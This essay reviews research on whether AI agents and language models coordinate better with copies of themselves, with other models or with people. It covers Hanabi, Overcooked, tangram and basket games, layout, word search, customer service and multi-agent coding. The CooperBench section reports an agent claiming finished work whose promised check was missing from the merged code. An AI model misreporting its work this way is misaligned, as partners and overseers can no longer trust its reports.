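Conventions matter even more in the card game Hanabi. Each player can see the partner's cards but not their own, and the two try to play cards in the right order for a maximum of 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints about colour or number. Good players use a hint to convey more than its literal meaning, which only works if the partner understands it the same way.

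Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with one of the strongest self-play methods of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other. In one pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Their remedy, *Other-Play*, makes such habits useless during training. Each agent sees the colours shuffled in its own way, so one agent's red might be the other's blue. An agent can't learn that a red hint means "play your newest card", because its partner may not see a red hint. In symbols, Other-Play looks for the strategy that maximises

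E[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where *J* is the team's average score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged.

Other-Play cannot solve the corridor problem. If training swaps left and right for one player half the time, the expected score is ½ for any *p* and *q*, so the agents have nothing to learn. Other-Play helps when one option stands out. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two players choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on a 1-point lever, but two strangers choosing among those nine at random would match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one of its kind, and they score 0.9 with both copies and strangers.

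In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues combined Other-Play with an extra training task in which the agent predicted whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

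The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play did, and the two together nearly closed the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers. Self-play scores barely fell, so the original agents had not needed their private conventions to score highly.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The downloaded self-play agent had done much better with AI partners, scoring 23.99 with copies of itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting settings.

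These scores support the output reading for Hanabi in 2020, but they don't settle the partner reading. The study had no games between two people, so some of the shortfall may come from ordinary human play. But the same people scored 6.6 points more with the Other-Play agent, and the two agents did about equally well with copies of themselves, so that part of the shortfall probably came from the self-play agent's habits.

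Other-Play also needs someone to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. This is easy for card colours, but finding such relabellings is computationally hard in general, as Cui, Hu and colleagues note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). They instead used a chain of agents, each learning to play with the one before it, and trained the whole chain at once. The agents achieved competitive results when paired with unfamiliar agents, including a bot that imitated human play. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried a version of this idea without success.

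### Varied training partners

Strouse and colleagues took a different approach, *Fictitious Co-Play*, which trains an agent with many kinds of partner. They first trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that they would settle on different conventions. They saved each one at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end, which gave them beginners, average players and experts. They then trained a new agent to play with all of these saved partners, which no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

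The new agent did much better when its training included less skilled partners, both beginners and average players, as well as fully trained ones. In Overcooked, its team delivered 10.6 soups per game with a stand-in for a human player, compared with 4.7 when it had trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that moved at random, the team delivered 8.6 soups, compared with 1.0. Agents that have practised only with experts seem to cope badly with their partners' mistakes.

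The agent also averaged 11.2 soups with a varied set of unfamiliar self-play agents, only slightly more than the 10.6 it averaged with the human stand-in. Neither figure is adjusted for the partners' ability, but the difference is much smaller than the gaps that self-play produces.

In games with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher overall than agents trained through self-play, with a population of agents that learned together, or with an imitation of human play. This comparison with older training methods doesn't show whether the agent did as well with people as with another agent.

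A varied population of training partners can still leave out things people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more steps. Agents that train for the highest score all make onion soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with them has never seen a partner make tomato soup, so it spoils the person's plan. Adding more agents with the same goal would not help, so later methods give some training partners hidden preferences.

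People's opinion of a partner does not always match the score. In the experiment by Strouse and colleagues, people made about as many deliveries with the population-trained agent as with the agent trained on imitated human play, but they clearly preferred the agent trained on imitated human play. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with two agents each, without telling them which ones. Agents with higher cross-play scores did not necessarily get better teamwork ratings. Researchers often use cross-play to choose agents for human partners because it is easy to run, so they could easily choose one that people dislike. Preferences may affect which teams employers set up, but they do not count under either the output reading or the partner reading.

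### Recent studies with people

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) compares a new method, IAD, with an older one, HiPT. In both, one part of the agent chooses a general skill and another part carries it out. Both types of agent played with unfamiliar self-play agents of low, medium and high skill, and with the same 24 people. The last row is the plain average of the five kitchens.

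| Kitchen | HiPT with unfamiliar agents | HiPT with people | IAD with unfamiliar agents | IAD with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 118 | 80 | 173 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 86 | 136 | 141 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 46 | 115 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 38 | 40 | 60 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 36 | 20 | 44 | 35 |
| Average | 75 | 64 | 107 | 95 |

Ahmad and colleagues report that their new method's gain over HiPT with people is 22% to 47%, but their scores give a gain of 30% to 75%. The method raised the average score by about 30 points with both agents and people, so the gap between the two stayed at 10 to 12 points. That fits the idea that better training makes models better partners for everyone without changing whom they work with best.

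The gap also depends heavily on the kitchen. Both methods did much better with people in Asymmetric Advantages and much better with agents in Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to avoid blocking each other. The study had only 24 people, and the agent partners included beginners, so the average gap could easily come from chance or differences in skill. A human stand-in would have been a poor substitute for the real participants. In Asymmetric Advantages, IAD scored 124 points with the stand-in and 198 with people, while in Coordination Ring it scored 97 with the stand-in and 60 with people.

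Other recent experiments have tested which training method suits people best. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds of Overcooked, each with a different type of agent. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play with six types. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) compared three types and included teams of two people and one agent. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) instead used a burrito-making game where players see only part of the kitchen. These comparisons show which of the tested methods works best with human partners. To show parity, the best agent would have to do as well with people as with unfamiliar agents of equal skill.

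Practice may also change the comparison. In the Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a strategy, while teams of a person and an agent stayed at about the same level. The people in the mixed teams tended to take over the deliveries, but this did not raise the score. A short experiment can therefore understate how well pairs of people would do with more practice, but it is less likely to understate a mixed team whose agent can't learn from one game to the next.

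### How far this applies to language models

A self-play agent in Hanabi has to invent its conventions during training. Language models learn from human text, so they start with many conventions that people already follow, and models from different developers share a lot of them. Language models should therefore lose less than self-play agents do when they work with people or other models instead of copies of themselves.

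*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in nine small games without human partners. Some models chose each move from a text description, and others wrote a program to play the whole game. Shared conventions sometimes helped a lot. In a tiny version of Hanabi, programs written by different models scored almost perfectly together because they all followed alphabetical order, matching A with 1 and C with 2. Older methods that ignore the meaning of labels would have chosen a safer option that scored lower. In a game about guessing a card from a related hint, models that chose their moves from text did about as well as people had in earlier research, and used the same strategies.

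Models from different developers still coordinate poorly when human text does not suggest a single answer. In another game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, but the players have not agreed what it means. She can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which leaves the team with 5 points if he then guesses correctly. Pairs of models from different developers averaged well below 5 points. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for the cat while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog, and each described its choice in its written reasoning as the usual or natural one.

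Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with its own copy, since it used the same code every time, but this was not true of language models in general. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it paid to show the animal in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. In the rest it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing. Self-play training would have removed this signal, because copies that used it would have earned less.

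More capable models did not reliably choose the safe option more often. Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, usually took it, while the company's much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. General progress therefore may not fix this kind of failure by 2035.

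A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions worked better. It does roughly what Other-Play does, but through the prompt instead of training. With it, the models consistently paid to show the animal. But it also made them too cautious in games where they could have developed a useful convention as they played, and it had less effect on models that wrote programs.

The Overcooked and Hanabi results are therefore strong evidence about agents that train together on one game, but weak evidence about today's language models, which mostly get their conventions from people. Training language models together could make the older results more relevant by rewarding habits that only the training partners share. Training across many environments may counteract this. Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might need more general habits, which people would also understand.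 Jha and colleagues later trained agents across many environments. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, another 2026 paper by Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, reports that this let the agents coordinate with new partners without further training.

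## Language models on the same task with a model or a human partner

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave a language model the same task with a model partner and with a human one. Few of these experiments measured solo scores, so most don't directly show how much teams lost through poor coordination. Where researchers also tested human-only teams, comparing the three kinds of team is a partial substitute. A mixed team should normally score between a model-only team and a human-only team, whether the stronger or the weaker partner matters more to the result. Some mixed teams have scored below both, probably because their members failed to coordinate, and others have scored above both, probably because they gained from their members' differences.

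### Describing tangrams

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs play a game that psychologists have long used to study conversation. Both players see the same ten tangrams, which are figures made from simple geometric shapes. The director describes one figure, and the matcher tries to pick it out. Both then learn which figure the matcher chose and whether it was right. They swap roles after every turn and play 50 turns, in five blocks that each include every figure once. The figures have no usual names, so partners do better if they agree on names as they play.

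In the experiment, 109 students played either with each other or with GPT-5, an OpenAI model. GPT-5 also played with a copy of itself. The model received the same instructions as the students, plus some about how to format its replies. A matcher who guessed at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct by the end | Words per description by the end | Word overlap by the end |
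|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 and a copy | 56% | 99% | 56 | roughly 0.86 |

Word overlap is the number of distinct words shared by two successive descriptions of the same figure, divided by the total number of distinct words in the two descriptions combined.

The pairs of people formed the usual conventions, starting with about 20 words per figure and soon switching to short comparisons, such as "the ice skater". The copies of GPT-5 also formed conventions, but long ones that described figures largely by their shapes. They started at 58 words and repeated most of the same words each time. Jones and colleagues point out that models can look back at earlier descriptions without error and have no natural reason to be brief, while speaking and listening take effort for people.

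The mixed pairs improved a little on all three measures, but at the end they still failed almost a third of the time. The person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

Lower human ability can't easily explain this. By the end, GPT-5 scored about 29 points lower with a person than with its copy. If people's weaker play had caused that gap, replacing the remaining GPT-5 with a second person should have lowered the score by about as much again, to about 41%, but two people scored 93%. The loss therefore seems to come from the pairing, which makes this the clearest evidence so far for the partner reading. People also did much worse with GPT-5 than with each other.

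At the start, the copies understood each other only slightly better than the mixed pairs did, scoring 2 points more in the first block. Their advantage came from adapting to each other during the game, which mixed pairs did much less successfully. This was partly because of how GPT-5 behaved as director. Directors usually stuck more closely to a description of a figure if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did this when its copy was the matcher, but showed no significant sign of it when the matcher was a person. People also sent longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, which may have delayed the switch to short names.

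A second experiment, with 142 people, tested whether GPT-5's style caused the mixed pairs' poorer results. GPT-5 was newly prompted to compare the figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Mixed pairs then wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, with a similar share of comparisons. They were more accurate than with the old prompt, but the improvement was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and they remained well behind human pairs in accuracy and word overlap. Attitudes to AI probably don't explain the remaining gap, because 59% of the people who played with this version of GPT-5 thought it was human.

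Two copies with the new prompt used short messages and achieved very high accuracy. This result is less independent than the others because Jones and colleagues had revised the prompt repeatedly while watching copies play. But it shows that brevity alone did not prevent GPT-5 from forming conventions.

Jones and colleagues suspect that partners need to interpret the figures similarly before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of a model share their training and two people share much of their experience, but a person and a model may interpret the same shapes differently. If so, prompting will not close the gap, though training might. Jones and colleagues cite work by Vaduguru and colleagues in which models formed conventions with human listeners after training that rewarded successful communication and short messages.

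The main weakness of the tangram study for this forecast is that every model pair consisted of two copies of the same model. Models from rival developers might also interpret the figures differently from each other, which would make a human partner look less unusual. The results also come from a single model, run in October 2025 at a low reasoning setting.

### Arranging baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from model pairs in a similar game. The director described 12 pictures of baskets one by one, and the matcher had to put the same pictures in the director's order. The partners could exchange as many messages as they liked. They kept their roles for four rounds, with the baskets in a new order each time. The study covered 89 pairs and 103 people. The model was GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched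 off so that it would reply quickly.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Average change in accuracy per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 points (not significant) |

The table shows GPT-5.2 in each role, paired with a person and with a copy of itself. When GPT-5.2 was the director, accuracy fell almost three times as fast with a human matcher as with a copy. When it was the matcher, accuracy fell with a copy as director but showed no clear decline with a human director. So a person seems to have been the worse partner for a model giving descriptions and perhaps the better partner for one receiving them. Both conclusions are uncertain because the groups were small and the results are trends rather than final scores.

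Researchers from both studies then looked into why pairs of models had improved in one game and got worse in the other. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 sessions of the basket game with copies of GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5. Half the sessions used a general instruction to be informative but concise, and the other half used a blunt instruction to shorten descriptions and reuse their wording. With the general instruction, pairs of GPT-5.5 used about 710 words per round. The blunt instruction cut this by 76%, and by the fifth round the director's descriptions averaged fewer than three words per basket, with 97.5% accuracy.

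The wording of the prompt therefore explains why only some pairs of models shortened their messages, but not why accuracy fell, because accuracy was high with both prompts. Memory is a likelier cause, although the researchers did not test it separately. In the first basket study, models had access to the earlier conversations but not the earlier pictures. In the follow-up, they had both, as in the tangram game. The researchers had also corrected their software between the two studies.

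Changes of this kind can turn a failing model pair into a nearly perfect one, so a low score for model pairs may reflect the set-up more than the models. This also applies to mixed pairs, which the follow-up did not test. Zeng and colleagues also caution that two copies of the same model may accept a shortened description more readily than two different models or two people would.

### Giving instructions for a page layout

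In Virdi and Pu's layout experiment, the model Claude Opus 4.8 built a web page from typed instructions. Its partner, called the speaker, could see a target layout of plain labelled boxes and tried to get the page to match it. The speaker was a person, Claude Opus 5, or one of two models from rival developers, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The builder stayed the same whichever speaker it worked with.

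The analysis covered only 11 human sessions, by six people. To score the pages, Virdi and Pu asked 19 other people which of two pages was closer to the target, and used their 718 choices to weight each kind of error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final pages averaged about 0.93 with Claude Opus 5 as the speaker and 0.75 with a person. Teams with a human speaker consistently scored lower than the model-only teams.

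This supports the output reading, at least for simple layouts. Virdi and Pu trace the gap mainly to the proportions of the boxes. People nearly matched the models at putting boxes in the right order and inside the right containers, but they scored lower than every model on the ratio of height to width. A person can see that a box is too wide without being able to say that it should be 42 pixels narrower. That looks like a lack of precision, which would hold the person back with any partner, so an on-screen ruler might help as much as a better builder.

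People also seem to have noticed errors but had little success getting Claude to fix them. In 43 of the 74 human turns that Virdi and Pu classified, people only asked for adjustments to boxes already on the page, and these turns produced 8.5% of the people's total progress. Either their wording was too vague for anyone, or a human builder would have understood "a bit wider" better than Claude did, in which case the problem was pairing a person with a model. Virdi and Pu suggest running the same task with two people, which would help show which explanation is right.

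Proportions probably don't explain the whole 0.18 gap between people and Claude. They make up about 22% of the maximum score under the weights Virdi and Pu fitted. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, people would have had to score about 0.8 lower than Claude on proportions to produce that gap without any other differences. Boxes missing from the page make up about 63% of the maximum score and probably explain some of the gap. People had at most 20 minutes per session, so some may have run out of time.

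The models' advantage did not come from writing more. Claude's instructions averaged over 700 characters and the human ones 214, but Claude still finished at about 0.93 with a 200-word limit or with extended reasoning turned off. It reached the same score when it could mention only four boxes at a time, though it worked in small steps, as people do. Showing Claude examples of the human instructions made no significant difference either.

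The scoring adds some uncertainty because the raters saw only pages from the human sessions, and about 12% of the pages from model speakers had more accurate proportions than any page the raters had seen. Virdi and Pu therefore call the comparison of proportions exploratory. With six people and no solo scores, the study does not settle whether the partner explains the difference in results.

### Searching for a hidden word

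Mixed groups did best in the word-guessing game of *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*. Players had to find a hidden word, such as "satellite", and each guess earned a score for how close it was in meaning, with about 202 points for an exact match. Each round allowed ten guesses, and the next player saw only the best guess so far and its score. The game had 503 human participants, 114 of them in the mixed groups.

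| Group | Average of the best scores in each round |
|---|---|
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | 72.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.25 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.08 |

Groups of people scored lower than the mixed groups overall but had caught up by the last two rounds. They did better than Gemini alone, which stopped improving after about the fifth round.

The researchers attribute the mixed groups' success to a balance between exploring (trying words from a new area of meaning) and exploiting (trying words closely related to the best one so far). When Gemini played only with copies of itself, it exploited in 99% of rounds, whether or not the best word so far was promising. In a game whose hidden word was "compass", its guesses clustered around topics such as musical instruments. People changed direction more often when the score was low. In the mixed groups,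 a person could move the search to a better area, and Gemini could then work through the nearby words efficiently.

Several other results fit this explanation. In a typical Gemini-only game, only 37% of the guesses were distinct words, compared with 58% in mixed games and 86% when one person played alone. Making Gemini's choices more random widened its range of words but didn't raise its scores. Neither the full history of guesses nor written advice from earlier players helped. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the score by 7.6 points, about a third of the 22.5-point gain from combining it with people.

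The researchers also conclude that the models and people adapted to each other, based on Gemini scoring better in its own rounds when people played the others. But Gemini may have scored better without changing its strategy, because a player who always searches close to the best word so far will score higher whenever that word is better. People's own scores were about the same in mixed groups as in human-only groups.

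The output reading is false in this game, whether the mixed groups are compared with copies of one model or with two different models. The mixed groups beat Gemini alone partly because people were better at the game. But that doesn't explain why the mixed groups also beat the human-only groups. Gemini must have contributed something that people lacked, so the result also counts against the partner reading.

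The tangram and word-search results can be reconciled because the tasks differ. Partners naming a tangram have to see it in the same way, so a partner who thinks differently is a handicap. In a search, a partner who thinks in the same way tends to get stuck in the same place. Work such as programming involves both, because partners have to agree on how their code fits together but also benefit when one thinks of an approach the other has missed. Whether the general claim comes true by 2035 will therefore depend partly on whether thinking alike or thinking differently matters more in the chosen tasks, and partly on whether developers can make models that explore more widely, which would remove the advantage people had in the word search.

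The players in the word search never talked to each other, so the study is better evidence for the value of different kinds of guess than for the value of conversation. The researchers cite some support from a freer task, a creative writing experiment by Shiiku and colleagues. AI-only groups scored higher at first but became less varied, while mixed groups gradually improved.

### Serving a customer

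In customer service, the agent needs information from the customer, and the customer needs the agent to change a booking or an order. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the same agent succeeded more often with most of the models that played the customer than with people. The human and simulated customers had the same facts in their instructions, so the difference lay mainly in how they passed them on. A person might begin by asking for help with a return and giving only the name Sarah, while a simulated customer would often include an email address and order number. As the customer, GPT-4o also tried another approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

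These differences are more in communication than in knowledge, so they partly support the partner reading. But the people were paid to act out a stranger's request, and a real customer who wants a refund may make more effort. Even so, the comparison will become more realistic if people start sending their own models to deal with a company's agent.

Seshadri and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with another GPT-4o as the customer. This set the agent's average success rate with the model customer at 50%. With about 220 people in the United States as customers, it was 45.2%.

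Even this difference depended on the people's dialect and age. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English, about the same as with the model, but in only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. For speakers of the latter aged 55 and over, the rate was 33.4%. An agent that understood more dialects might have done as well with people as with the model.

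How Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks also affects the comparison. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the model customer had failed all five attempts. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, and the model customer might have succeeded on some of these tasks in a sixth attempt. It might likewise have failed on another attempt at some of the tasks it had always completed.

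Attempts to make a model behave like a human partner have had little success. In the tangram study, a prompt gave GPT-5 a human style but did not make its results match those of people. Examples of human instructions barely changed Claude's performance in the layout task. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale because, although some of its habits became more human, others became less so. The differences between human and model partners therefore seem to involve more than tone, and developers may need to train models on human behaviour to remove them.

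### A company's platform game

The game studio and research company Skillprint (2026) reported a very different result in a November press release. In the game, players controlled characters joined by a virtual rope and had to move together to get through eight levels of obstacles and puzzles. According to Skillprint, human-only teams won 84% of their games and teams of different models won 14%. The models were recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3.

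This is only a human-team comparison. The release mentions 128 games with mixed teams but doesn't give their win rate, which is the figure needed for the forecast. It reports only that teams of two people and one model did better when a person directed the strategy than when the model did. Similarly, in the basket study, mixed pairs maintained their performance better when the person gave the descriptions.

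The 84% for human-only teams is based on only 25 games, of which they won 21. The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 94%, so chance can't explain a lead this large over the 14% from 800 model-only games, but other differences, such as team size, could. The models won less often in teams of three or four than in teams of two, and the release does not give the size of the human-only teams. If the people mostly played in pairs, the comparison favoured them.

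The interface may have favoured people even more. A game of jumping and climbing with a rope suits players who can watch the screen continuously and react within a fraction of a second, and a model that can't time a jump will lose with any partner. It is unclear from the release whether the models saw images or a text description, how often they could act, or whether the game waited for them. When people played with models, they waited longer, which suggests that the models were slow, and there were also more falls.

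One way to check would be to have a single model control all the characters. If it still lost most games, the difficulty would be in playing the game, not in working with others. Skillprint, which sells this kind of evaluation to AI companies, presents the result as evidence that models collaborate poorly, but without solo scores it can't separate collaboration from skill at the game. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found the reverse on a different type of task, where model teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151.

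### Experiments without a model-only team

Larger experiments with mixed teams of people and AI often don't also pair models with each other. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The mixed teams made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while the pairs of people produced better images. These results show whether people work better with AI than with each other, but testing the forecast would also require pairs of AI agents.

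Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, measured what each model could do alone. Their task was a small maze in which a model and a person each had a marker, and the team won when either marker reached the target. On every turn, the model could move its own marker or ask the person to move theirs. Three of the four models solved at least 98% of mazes alone. When the person's route was two steps shorter than the model's, these three models asked the person to move on about 80% of first turns, and otherwise they almost never did. Command R, an older model from Cohere that solved only 22% of mazes alone, did not show this pattern.

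Strong models can therefore recognise when a human partner is useful, at least in a task this simple. However, on about a fifth of first moves they ignored a person who was closer to the target, and none of the four models ever made a first move that left the direction entirely to the person. Li and colleagues used four of the paper's own authors as the human players and did not pair a model with another model. Doing so would show whether a model defers more readily to another model than to a person.

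The direct comparisons cover games, page layout and customer service, but not programming, negotiation or research. The table below lists them, along with Skillprint's result. "For" marks results that favour the claim that models collaborate better with each other than with people.

| Study | Task | People | Model-only result | Mixed result | Output reading | Partner reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
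| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Describing tangrams | 109 | 99% correct | About 70% correct | For | For, but only with copies |
| Zeng and colleagues | Arranging baskets | 103 | Accuracy fell 5.3 points a round | Fell 15.3 points with the model directing, no clear change with the person directing | Unclear | Depends on the model's role |
| Virdi and Pu | Page layout | 6 | 0.93 with Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | For | Unclear |
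| *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* | Word search | 503 | 64 to 73 points | 88 points | Against | Against |
| Zhou and colleagues | Customer service | 451 | Up to 77.8% success | 63.6% success | For, with most models | Weakly for |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Shopping requests | About 220 in the US | 50% success | 45.2% success | Weakly for | Unclear |
| Skillprint | Platform game | Not stated | 14% of games won | Not stated | No evidence | No evidence |

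## What teams of models gain and lose

In the tangram and basket games, pairs of copies ranged from nearly perfect to worse in every round. These results leave open whether models collaborate well with each other at all. Researchers usually test this by comparing a team of models with a single model that does all the work.

### Two agents writing code

The tasks in CooperBench, which Khatua and colleagues published in January 2026, come from 34 pools of features for real software libraries. For each pool, programmers wrote one combined solution that passes every test, so any two features in a pool are compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the features' separate reference solutions conflict, so two agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code.

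Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and can take up to 100 actions, such as editing a file or running a test. Its messages reach its partner at the partner's next step. When a program merges the two copies of the code, a small model resolves conflicts that come only from formatting. The pair succeeds if the changes merge and the result passes the tests for both features.

Across five models from 2025, the pairs succeeded on average 30% less often than one agent building both features. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2, the drop was about 50%. A pair had twice as many actions as a single agent, and a larger allowance didn't improve the results, so having too few actions doesn't explain the drop. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks may leave agents with effort to spare for coordination.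 On the hardest tasks, a single agent often fails too, so a pair can't do much worse.

Blocking all messages between the agents did not significantly change their success rate, although they had plenty to gain from talking. When they could send messages, they spent up to 20% of their steps on them. Messages did reduce conflicts between the agents' edits, especially when the agents planned first. Edits conflicted in 29.4% of runs that started with a plan and 51.5% of runs that didn't. However, agreeing on where to edit is easier than agreeing on what the code should do. In one run, two agents settled exactly which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use, and the task failed.

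Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't have found out earlier because neither agent could see the other's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as not answering a direct question.

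The most common failure may come partly from how developers train models. Khatua and colleagues suggest that models learn to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. A partner working on a separate copy of the code makes many such claims, and most are true. If this explanation is right, models should have the same trouble with a human programmer who works on a separate copy.

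In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work. Assuming that features succeed or fail independently, a pair with a 68.6% success rate gets each feature right about 83% of the time. At that rate, three features would all work in 57% of tasks and four in 47%. The actual rates were much lower, so the extra agents probably also made the others' work harder.

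In some successful pairs, the agents confirmed with each other how they would divide the work, or one offered the other a choice between two complete plans. They did this without instructions, but only rarely. Improving the prompts helped only slightly, but Khatua and colleagues think training that rewards success could make this behavior more reliable.

### One agent or several on the same budget

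Teams of models often use more computing than the single model they outperform. Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces while it reasons. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film, where that person was born, and who governed the place at the time.

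They also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has to work with, and *M* the messages that team members pass on after reading *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages written from *C* can leave out useful information but can't add any. It follows that the lowest error rate anyone could achieve with *C* is no higher than the lowest achievable with *M*. An agent that has *C* could always write the messages itself and then answer exactly as the agent reading them would.

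The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, each agent does one step and passes its result to the next agent. In the debate team, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers, then another step combines the results.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
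| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams led only at the lowest budget, which was too small for any system to reason usefully. With 10,000 tokens, the debate team almost caught up, but the sequential team was still about 4 points behind.

Some individual results favoured teams. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder questions, compared with 41.9% for the single agent, though prompting the single agent to analyse the question for longer raised its score to 45.5%. The sequential team also did better than the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input with random text. Dividing the work into steps seems to help when one agent has trouble telling relevant material from noise. The theory allows for this because it assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything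 in *C*, and real models do not.

On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the sequential team was right on 72, and only the single agent was right on 124. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but more often it led the team away from the question.

The theory's main limit for this forecast is its assumption that messages contain nothing new. A human partner, or a model with different training, may know things that were never in *C*. The argument also doesn't cover jobs in which no single agent can have all the information. It applies best to copies of one model working on a question that any of them could answer alone.

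The advantage of teams also seems to shrink as models improve. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* compared 260 combinations of models and team structures on six benchmarks, with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. A single agent's performance was the best predictor of whether a team helped. Once a single agent performed above a certain level, adding more agents was unlikely to help, and this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the cases held back for checking. By the early 2030s, companies may have little reason to form model-only teams for tasks that one model can handle, and the comparison between model-only teams and mixed teams of people and models will matter most for work that has to be split up.

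### Why teams fall short of their best member

A team in which one member knows the answer could do well just by listening to that member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tested this with exercises such as ranking 15 items by how useful they would be to a crew stranded on the Moon. In one version, one of the four agents received the experts' reasoning about every item. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds, and a vote on their final answers decided the team's ranking.

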